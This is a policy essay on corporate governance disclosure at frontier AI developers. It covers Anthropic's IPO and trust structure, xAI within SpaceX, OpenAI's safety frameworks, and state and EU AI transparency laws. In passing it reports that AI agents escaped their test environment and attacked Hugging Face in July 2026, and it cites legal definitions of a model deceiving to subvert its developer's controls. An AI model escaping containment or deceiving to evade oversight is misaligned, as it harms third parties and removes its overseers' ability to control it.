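The cover of the S-1 states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The qualifier matters because, according to an Associated Press story summarised in HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses three directors outright and nominates a fourth, but no one can appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The Associated Press expected the founders to control that committee.

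A listed company would normally need independent directors on its nominating committee, which at Anthropic can limit the trust. But Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

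Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to delay a new model by two months for further tests, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants to release it now. The trustees cannot order the delay. They can only choose directors who might vote for it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Anthropic's S-1 denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

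The board has seven seats. Assume that the three directors whom the trust chooses freely favour the delay, while the three elected in the general vote oppose it. The result then depends on the fourth trust seat:

- If its occupant agrees with the trustees, the board delays the model by four votes to three.
- If its occupant sides with Amodei, the release goes ahead, and the trustees can't replace that director unless the nominating committee consents.
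- If the seat is empty, the vote is three to three. Under the certificate that loops read in early October, the chief executive breaks ties, so the release goes ahead.

The third outcome was realistic, because loops found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant at the time. Unless the new charter changed the tie-breaking rule, the trust needs the fourth seat filled to win a divided vote, and it needs the committee's consent to fill it.

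Replacing the other three directors would not help the trustees in this case, since those three already support them. The three could still make a chief executive's job harder by asking awkward questions, resigning publicly or refusing to support other plans. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, also make up the board's safety and risk committee. Regulation S-K covers the charters of audit, pay and nominating committees but has no equivalent provision for a safety committee, so it does not specifically require Anthropic to publish what this committee can decide.

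### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 the worry was that investors could get rid of the trust. That worry was still current in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) described a paper in which the key difference between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's was that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust arrangement.

As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the people who can overrule the trust after the offering are the founders and employees acting together. This would explain the otherwise odd Class E stock, which gives employees votes on specified protections but no money. If he is right, Anthropic has largely removed the danger that Amazon, Google or a hostile fund will dismantle the trust, and the remaining danger comes from inside the company.

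That is reassuring to the extent that employees would be a good check. They know more than outside investors about whether a model is safe, and many joined because of Anthropic's stated mission. But most also own shares that could lose value if a product were delayed. If a dispute became so serious that the founders tried to overrule the trust, it would probably resemble OpenAI's in November 2023, with employees having to choose between a popular chief executive and trustees they had hardly met.

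Zinner puts more emphasis on the trust, noting that the founders' majority in the general vote does not let them elect the whole board. Both readings fit the share classes. The disagreement is about how people would use their powers, and it is better informed than Stein-Perlman's could have been with only the Delaware certificate.

### The offering goes ahead

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, began trading on Nasdaq the next day and closed the sale on 20 November. The company and its founders sold about 980 million shares for $81 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) called the offering the biggest of its kind in history.

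Anthropic warned investors in the S-1 that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote", but demand still pushed the price above the planned range of $70 to $78. This weakens one argument for keeping governance documents private, that publishing unusual terms would scare off investors. However, this is only one case, and Anthropic was growing so quickly that investors might have accepted almost any terms.

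### What SpaceX's prospectus could show about xAI

SpaceX had already absorbed xAI when it went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Reuters compared the offering with Anthropic's plan to divide control among seven founders, and said SpaceX's concentrated power with Musk. Whoever controls SpaceX now also controls xAI, with no trust or separate nonprofit between them.

A parent's prospectus gives little detail about how a subsidiary is governed. Regulation S-K requires the charter and bylaws of SpaceX, which is selling the shares, but not those of xAI. The rules on independent directors likewise concern SpaceX's board, so a reader could learn who sits on its audit committee without finding out who at xAI approves the release of a new Grok model.

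The problem is worse at large companies because Regulation S-K often requires disclosure only of what is material, broadly meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and it also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet service. A change in xAI's internal safety rules could therefore matter a great deal to the public while hardly affecting the value of SpaceX's shares.

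Musk runs several companies that do business with one another, and securities law now requires SpaceX to report deals above $120,000 with the others if he has a material interest in them. This is one improvement on xAI's time as a private company, when it had no such duty to the public.

### Companies that wait, and OpenAI's draft

These rules apply to a company when it seeks public investors or, in some cases, when it already has thousands of shareholders. A laboratory that can raise enough money privately may never be subject to them, however capable its models are. Anthropic was five years old and had raised about $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, before it had to show anyone its bylaws.

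Even a company that decides to go public can keep its draft S-1 confidential while the SEC's staff reviews it. It must publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, the series of presentations at which it markets the shares. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, exactly 15 days before it began its road show and announced its price range on 10 November. The draft had been confidential for 147 days before publication, and trading began 24 days after publication.

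Confidential review is reasonable because it lets a company correct mistakes before competitors and journalists see them, and abandon an offering without having revealed its finances. The 15 days may be enough for investors, since they can decline to buy. But someone who wants to know whether a trust can restrain an AI developer may have needed the answer years before a share sale.

OpenAI is the clearest example. It submitted its own confidential draft in June 2026, the same month as Anthropic, but has put off the sale and does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). In the meantime, the draft is available to the SEC's staff but not to the public. The Republican attorneys general and the EyesOnOpenAI coalition wrote to the SEC about Altman's conflicts of interest without being able to see what OpenAI had disclosed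 about those conflicts. If OpenAI drops the offering, the draft may never become public.

If the offering goes ahead, OpenAI will have to file the company's bylaws, name the directors it considers independent and report its larger dealings with insiders. The contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right over the company might also count as a material contract, which OpenAI would have to file, perhaps with redactions. The foundation's own bylaws and conflict-of-interest policy are less likely to appear, because OpenAI Group PBC would be selling the shares and the exhibit rules do not automatically extend to the nonprofit that controls it.

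## What the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 make developers publish

OpenAI can keep its draft prospectus confidential until it decides to sell shares, but it is already subject to newer laws written for AI developers. These laws apply based on how much computing power a developer uses and how much revenue it has, so they cover private companies as well as listed ones. They also cover subsidiaries such as xAI, which has to count SpaceX's revenue along with its own. They mainly require developers to publish a safety framework, which contains a developer's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A framework would be a natural place to explain who can stop a release, but legislators let developers decide how much to explain.

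### California's SB 53

California's governor approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

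A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, most of them technical, such as capability thresholds, outside testing and the security of unreleased models. The ninth is "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes," but the law doesn't define those practices.

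A developer could probably satisfy the ninth item by writing that a vice-president is responsible for the framework and reports to the board every quarter. Readers still wouldn't know who appoints the board, whether the vice-president can delay a model, or whether a director owns shares in a major supplier. *California's SB 53*, an explainer by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the requirement as "documentation of governance structures", which makes it sound more demanding than it is.

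Developers may redact material where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This would be a reasonable rule for governance documents too, since little in a typical conflict-of-interest policy would qualify for redaction. But the rule covers only material redacted from the framework, so a developer that never included its safety committee's mandate there doesn't have to explain the omission.

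In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant framework, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false statement about its handling of catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Legislators originally set the maximum at $10 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

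The same amendments removed risk assessments of models that developers use internally from the public disclosure rules. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents to the same office. The California Legislature exempted both kinds of report from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must report yearly on incidents to the legislature and governor, using anonymised and aggregated information that will not show which developer had which problem.

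OpenAI may not have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack met each of those conditions.

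SB 53 does give directors some information they might not otherwise get. A large developer must let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, and it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. The drafters seem to have had a company with one board in mind. Zico Kolter sits only on the OpenAI foundation's board, so SB 53 alone may not entitle him to the reports, in which case he would have to rely on the 2025 memorandum with California.

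### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

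The amendments brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue. Like SB 53, the Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, the framework must cover thresholds for catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, among other subjects.

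Unlike California, New York also requires a disclosure statement. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file the statement with the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The statement gives the company's identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, information about its ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Large developers also share the department's costs of running the scheme.

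The ownership rule comes closest in these laws to making developers disclose who controls them. But it requires the company to file the statement with a regulator, not to publish it. The department has broad power to make rules under the Act, and those rules may affect how much outsiders see.

The information may also be less useful than it sounds. OpenAI is private, so it would have to provide its ownership details. Anthropic probably would not, because it is now publicly traded, although it already discloses its large shareholders under securities law. xAI could perhaps comply by naming SpaceX as its parent. A list of owners also may not show who controls a company. If Anthropic were still private and ranked its owners by financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would come last, despite its power over the board.

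An office in the department will administer the Act and enforce some of its provisions, while New York's attorney general enforces others. The deal that Hochul and legislators negotiated in December 2025 set maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Earlier versions had maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and normally 15 days in California.

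### The EU's code of practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers that sign this chapter send their full safety framework and a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information from them.

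The code is somewhat more specific than SB 53 about governance, because a signatory must allocate responsibility within the company for overseeing and managing severe risks. In its public *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and the EU, OpenAI states that OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for following the code and that its board of directors oversees severe risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI does not name those directors or explain how they divide the work with the foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

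OpenAI describes this 20-page document as the public summary of its framework for the EU, and uses the same document as its complete framework for California. EU officials therefore presumably have a longer version, which these rules give neither the public nor California any right to see.

### Documents that the laws leave out

The table shows which governance documents, or facts from them, a developer must publish or file under each set of rules.

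| Document or fact | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board structure | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bylaws | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Safety responsibilities | A general description, to the public | Much as in California | A fuller account to the AI Office, and a summary to the public |
| Ownership | Nothing | To the regulator, if the company is privately or closely held | Nothing |

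Eleven of the table's fifteen cells are empty. None of these laws requires a developer to state whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, even if its models might help someone build a biological weapon. American charities that file the full Form 990, including small ones, must state whether they have one.

California's legislators found that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient, so they made publishing the frameworks a legal duty. AI developers had no similar habit of publishing bylaws or conflict policies, which partly explains why the law doesn't cover those documents. Nothing in the findings suggests that legislators considered requiring their publication. Legislators were trying to reduce catastrophic risk, and may have assumed that corporate law already regulated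 boards well enough.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. An auditor could read documents that the public can't, and could find out whether a safety committee met before a release. But auditors need a standard, and if they use the developer's own framework, a company that has promised very little will pass more easily.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 deals more directly with boards. President Trump and executives from six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that created the committee but kept its mandate private would face no legal penalty.

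Congress could replace some of these rules. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write state measures such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into national law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines the plan in detail. In the same week, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. California and New York already let officials accept federal standards in place of their own for incident reports, but not for safety frameworks. If Congress copied the state laws and also overrode them, most of the empty cells in the table would stay empty, and the states could lose the power to fill them.

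### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI already had a safety framework when SB 53 took effect. Its *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework alongside the older document.

The coalition Not For Private Gain called the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one. It gave four examples, which the table compares with the text of both documents. The Safety Advisory Group in the third row is an internal panel of OpenAI leaders.

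| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous capabilities | OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | No such rule; OpenAI will not deploy a model while its remaining risk is too high |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with third parties if it decides a release warrants this and testing is available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
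| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and assesses safeguards | Recommends, and may propose changes to the framework |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers major new internal agents, and requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models | Covers internal use "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight |

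The coalition is right on the first point. OpenAI copied its description of the most dangerous level of hacking ability almost word for word into the new framework, where it became "Tier 3", but left out the instruction to halt. OpenAI implies a limit by allowing continued development and internal use where the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not say what happens to development when the risk is unacceptable. However, the old promise was narrower than the coalition suggests, because it applied only until OpenAI had specified the necessary safeguards.

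The frameworks differ less on outside testing. The old one let OpenAI decide whether a release needed third-party testing, but once it decided that testing was needed, it was supposed to arrange it if it could. The new framework never requires OpenAI to arrange outside testing. This probably satisfies California's SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties but doesn't require it to use any.

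The Safety Advisory Group has lost less than the coalition's comparison implies, because it never made the final decisions. According to an appendix to the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes every final decision and appoints the group's members for one-year terms. He can also act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The appendix is still the most useful description of safety decisions that OpenAI has published. In the new framework, OpenAI covers responsibility for risk in about a page and refers readers to this appendix for detail.

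That appendix dates from April 2025, six months before the reorganisation, and describes the Safety and Security Committee as part of the board of a single OpenAI. In that account, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the board holds the power to reverse a decision. Under the 2025 memorandum, the committee itself can require OpenAI to halt a release. OpenAI's current legal framework therefore refers readers to an outdated account of the committee's powers. The framework itself mentions the committee only as a body that receives important changes to the document "for oversight".

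The coalition's fourth point is the most serious, because OpenAI's new wording may also be narrower than the law. SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from the internal use of models, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's statement of scope mentions only the risk of circumvention. Other parts of the document allow for risk assessment during development, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the document as a whole complies. That wording might also cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they had escaped their test environment. But it might not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to help design a weapon, because that would not necessarily involve circumventing oversight.

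Not For Private Gain's description is less fair to the parts of the new framework that go further than the old one, the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also makes loss of control its own category and brings back manipulation. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework that year. However, the new manipulation section has no risk tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

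In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties. In the new document, OpenAI adds that the two together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework can use different definitions of risk because it is meant to develop with the science.

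This explanation is reasonable, but nothing in it required OpenAI to leave the halt out of the legal version or to write "may" where it had written "will". The laws define catastrophic risk in their own way, the EU requires developers to cover subjects that OpenAI had dropped, and one document for both would have been awkward. A company may also want to try out a new safety practice before it makes a legal commitment.

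### Why a binding framework may promise less

Under SB 53, a developer can face penalties for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less in it. Suppose two developers have equally careful safety committees, but one framework says the committee must approve every release in advance and the other says it "provides oversight" of releases. Each developer releases a model on a Friday and gets its committee's signature the following Monday. The first has broken its framework and could owe California up to $1 million, while the second has complied with its own. The first developer's lawyers would then have reason to recommend the second's wording next year.

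The fine alone would hardly matter to OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. A lawsuit would be a bigger worry, because California's attorney general could demand internal records and OpenAI would have to explain any finding against it to investors before a share sale.

OpenAI encountered this problem in February 2026, when critics claimed that it had broken California's new law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim. Not For Private Gain connects the episode with doubts about whether OpenAI was following its Preparedness Framework. Three months later, OpenAI published a separate document as the framework that California could enforce. The timing fits the incentive but doesn't prove that it motivated OpenAI, because OpenAI also had to satisfy the EU code.

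OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, might meet the Preparedness Framework's highest threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI paused many Astra workloads, although some that met its new security requirements continued. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and confirmed Astra's critical rating on 1 September.

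Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on what counts as having "specified" the safeguards. OpenAI had listed measures for Astra, such as isolated testing and restricted network access, but not in its Preparedness Framework. It had also written in the framework that it expected to update it before any model became that dangerous. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising. OpenAI could reply that it had set the standards elsewhere before work resumed, and that the halt clause doesn't say where they have to appear.

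If the halt had been in the Frontier Governance Framework, California's attorney general could have asked a court to decide. Because OpenAI left it out, the attorney general could not use the most direct route under SB 53. The law still covers the Preparedness Framework to some extent, because it also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a company that sincerely meant to halt and later changed its mind would have a good defence.

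OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet. If OpenAI makes an important change to the legal framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not clearly require the same for changes to the Preparedness Framework, even though the legal framework relies on that document's appendix to explain who makes decisions.

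The old framework had plenty of loopholes too. Soon after the 2025 update, a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it "isn't much of a commitment". Developers also write flexible promises when nobody can fine them, so SB 53 can't be the only reason they do it.

The wording of the laws seems to have made a difference, though. OpenAI's new framework is broader than the old one mainly where legislators or the EU were specific, as with the $1 billion threshold, loss of control and manipulation. It is weaker on outside testing, where SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's approach. The governance clause is just as open-ended, and OpenAI met it with a few paragraphs and a reference to an outdated appendix.

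A duty to publish existing governance documents would create a somewhat different incentive. A developer writes its safety framework partly for regulators and can keep its real procedures in another document. Bylaws and committee contracts already determine what directors can do, so OpenAI could not weaken the contract that gives its safety committee a veto without weakening the veto as well. It could still move the important details into a document the law didn't cover, much as its 2016 bylaws left each committee's powers to a separate board resolution.

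## The case for mandatory publication, and the evidence that disclosure changes conduct

Legislators left bylaws, committee mandates and conflict-of-interest policies out of the AI laws of 2025 and 2026. Campaigners, researchers and former OpenAI employees have given several reasons to include them. One reason, tax exemption, applies only to charities, and a related one applies to companies that claim a public mission. The others apply to any frontier developer. Nearly all the reasons depend on the assumption that people behave differently when outsiders can read the rules they work under. Researchers have tested this assumption on charities, listed companies, paid advisers and medical trials, with mixed results.

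### Promises that outsiders can't check

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell the public that a body other than management has a say over safety. That body's powers depend on the wording of a document, and outsiders who can't read the document have to trust the company's account of those powers. A developer that wants people to rely on such a promise should therefore have to publish the document.

Not For Private Gain makes this argument when it asks for the contract that gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee its approval right. It also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If readers had the definition of "safety and security", they could at least judge whether OpenAI had to ask the committee about the Pentagon contract.

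Google DeepMind has a similar problem. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Google DeepMind answered the institute's survey, but the institute still could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Readers can't assess a claim that a company's directors are independent without knowing how the company defines the term. In spring 2025 Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, used SEC filings, news reports and the business database Crunchbase to examine the ten directors whom OpenAI listed as independent. It found that at least seven of them, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, told the newsletter that in 2019 OpenAI had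 defined independence by whether a director held equity in OpenAI, but that the legal test also covers interests in suppliers and customers. If OpenAI had published its standard, readers could have seen this difference themselves.

This argument gives no reason to demand documents from a developer that openly leaves every decision to its chief executive, because it has promised no safeguard to verify. Publication also achieves little if nobody reads the documents. xAI was still describing itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, although the state register had shown otherwise for a year.

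### Access that a company can take back

A company that publishes its rules voluntarily can stop at any time, and it has most reason to stop when the rules would embarrass it. Voluntary publication is therefore least dependable in a crisis, when outsiders most need the documents. The usual example is OpenAI, which withdrew its offer to show its governing documents. OpenAI says it changed its policy before the crisis of November 2023, so the case shows only that a company can withdraw access, not that a crisis leads it to do so.

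*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models and practices, as the index does each year. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. No scandal seems to have prompted the change, and companies may stop disclosing things simply because nobody makes them continue.

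The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Its reviewers concluded that the industry could no longer rely on self-governance for its credibility and needed outside verification.

Copies of a governance document survive after a company withdraws it. OpenAI, for example, can't remove its 2016 bylaws from California's registry. But each amendment makes an old copy less useful, and a company that has stopped publishing can amend its rules without anyone outside noticing. A legal duty to publish would therefore have to cover new versions as well as the first.

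### People who bear the risk but own no shares

Company law gives owners some access to a company's documents, but a powerful model can also harm people who own no part of the company that built it, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. These outsiders didn't accept the risk and can't get rid of it by selling shares, so supporters of publication conclude that the law should give outsiders access too. Wan and colleagues make a broader claim, calling transparency about AI companies' practices "an essential public good".

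The claim is stronger for OpenAI because, as Not For Private Gain notes, the public is also the charity's beneficiary. A beneficiary of an ordinary private trust can generally ask the trustees for a copy of the trust's terms. The public has no equivalent right and depends on two attorneys general to read the documents on its behalf.

Exposure to a risk does not obviously entitle anyone to a company's bylaws, though. A 1986 federal right-to-know law lets Americans who live near a chemical plant look up the toxic substances it releases, but they can't demand its owner's board resolutions. On that model, AI developers should have to publish test results and incidents but could keep most of their governance documents private.

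Supporters can reply that in AI the dangerous event is often a decision. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and it mattered then who had the power to stop the tests and whether anyone had to tell them about the signs. This is a good reason to publish a safety committee's mandate and the rules for dismissing directors, but a much weaker reason to publish the mandate of the committee that sets executives' pay.

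### What a charity owes the public

Charities pay no tax on most of their income, and their donors can usually deduct what they give. Other taxpayers make up the difference, so advocates of disclosure argue that the public should be able to see how charities are run. Congress has accepted part of this argument by opening charities' tax returns and exemption applications to public inspection.

Until OpenAI reorganised, its charity's tax exemption was worth little. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the tax on all of the charity's 2022 revenue would have been about $9,300. Now, if the foundation sold $10 billion of its shares, for which it paid almost nothing, it would avoid nearly all of the roughly $2.1 billion in tax that a taxable corporation would owe.

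The main benefit of OpenAI's nonprofit status may have been recruitment rather than money. Chan Loui told Obsolete that emails released in Musk's lawsuit showed that the need to recruit drove the founders' reasoning. In a 2025 court brief, twelve former employees argued that the nonprofit structure had been essential to attracting people who were told they would be building AI for humanity rather than for shareholders. One of them, Todor Markov, called OpenAI's Charter "a smokescreen". If a company recruits people by telling them that a board will protect its mission, they have a fair claim to know whether the board can do so.

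Unlike the argument from tax exemption, this claim applies to a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic. Neither applies to an ordinary company such as Google or Meta. A law based only on these two arguments would require the most documents from the developers that had made the biggest promises, and a developer could avoid the requirement by dropping its public mission.

### One rule for every developer

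Suppose OpenAI and Google each have a safety committee whose mandate contains the same loophole, and only OpenAI publishes its mandate. Journalists write about OpenAI's loophole, opposing lawyers quote it, and Google gets no attention. OpenAI can foresee this, so it would keep its mandate private. If the law makes both companies publish on the same day, neither suffers for going first, and readers can compare the two mandates.

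The behavior of the largest developers gives some support for this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute saw a similar problem in safety frameworks, where developers leave themselves room to relax their rules if competitors do.

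There is less evidence that openness hurts a company. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the index without obvious damage, although it sells mainly to businesses, which may expect such information from a supplier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. The penalty for disclosing first may therefore be small, but if the reward is also small, most companies will still wait.

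This argument only works for a rule that covers all frontier developers, because a duty limited to charities would make OpenAI the lone publisher.

### Charities' answers and their donations

Form 990 has given researchers a way to test whether anyone responds to governance disclosures. In *The Effect of Nonprofit Governance on Donations*, Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015) used answers to the governance questions that the IRS added in 2008, from a sample of 10,846 organisations between 2008 and 2010. They grouped the answers into seven aspects of governance, such as written policies and independent audits, and compared them with the donations and government grants each charity received. Charities with better answers on most of these aspects tended to receive more of both.

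This doesn't establish that the answers brought in the donations. A well-run charity is likely to have both a conflict policy and a good fundraising department, and the researchers could only partly adjust for such differences. The study also measured how donors responded, not whether charities behaved better. *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (2017), by the same three researchers, examined conduct more directly, using the form's question about significant theft or misuse of assets. Charities with stronger monitoring, including independent audits, were less likely to report any.

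Little of this carries over to OpenAI. Its foundation is funded by its shares in the company, so donors can't put pressure on it by withholding money. Employees, customers and investors could put pressure on the company, but the study did not cover them. The study also relied on answers to questions rather than on the documents, so OpenAI would have scored well on its conflict policy while keeping the text private.

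### Boards that had to comply or explain

A British rule about company boards is a closer comparison. In 1992 a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury recommended that boards have at least three outside directors, and that the same person not be both chairman and chief executive. Companies listed in London didn't have to follow the code, but they had to state whether they complied and explain any departures.

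*The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover* (Dahya, McConnell and Travlos, 2002) studied more than 400 British industrial companies before and after the Cadbury code. Chief executives lost their jobs more often afterwards, and the link between poor performance and dismissal became stronger, mainly at companies that had adopted the recommended changes to their boards. A rule that required only disclosure therefore seems to have changed how boards treated chief executives. However, the code also set out what a good board looked like, which a duty merely to publish bylaws would not do.

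Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, examined 245 companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations that told investors very little. AI developers could answer a question as open as line 19 of Form 990 in the same way. This would be harder if they had to publish an existing contract, because the wording is already set.

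Mandatory disclosure could have a drawback for companies with a public mission. In 1964 the US Congress extended disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the stock exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, estimated that the most affected companies' shares returned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than those of comparable listed companies between the law's proposal and the date it took effect. They think disclosure made managers focus more on shareholder value, which benefited investors. At an AI developer, the same effect could weaken a board that was supposed to put safety first.

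In both countries, shareholders could act on what they read by selling, complaining or voting against directors. A member of the public who read OpenAI's committee contract and found it weak couldn't dismiss anyone, and Anthropic's outside shareholders can't outvote a majority of its founders. The British results are therefore encouraging mainly where an attorney general, a workforce or a big customer can act in the shareholders' place.

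### Advisers who admit a conflict

The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure comes from an experiment with jars of coins. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, recruited about 150 students. Some estimated the value of the coins after a brief look from a distance, with advice from others who had examined the jars closely. When the researchers paid advisers according to how accurate the estimates were, the advisers suggested about $16 on average. When they paid advisers for high estimates, the average suggestion was about $20 if the estimators didn't know about the payment and about $24 if they did.

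The estimators discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough, so they earned less than when they didn't know. The researchers suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount their advice, while others may have felt that being honest about the conflict left them free to pursue their own interests.

This could happen in a boardroom. Altman had a large stake in Helion when he vouched for it to OpenAI's board. If the directors knew about the stake, he might have felt freer to promote the company, and they might not have allowed enough for his bias. Disclosure to the board is therefore a poor substitute for keeping an executive with a financial interest out of the discussion.

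The experiment is less relevant to a public register of interests because the students couldn't get rid of their conflicts, whereas an executive can sell shares or decline a seat on a supplier's board. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) ran three further experiments in which advisers could avoid a conflict. Advisers who faced disclosure were more likely to avoid it, apparently because they preferred to have nothing to declare. Both sets of experiments involved small sums and brief encounters between strangers, so we can't use them to predict what someone with a billion-dollar stake would do. Still, the results support disclosure that comes early enough for the person to avoid the conflict.

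### Results that researchers had to report

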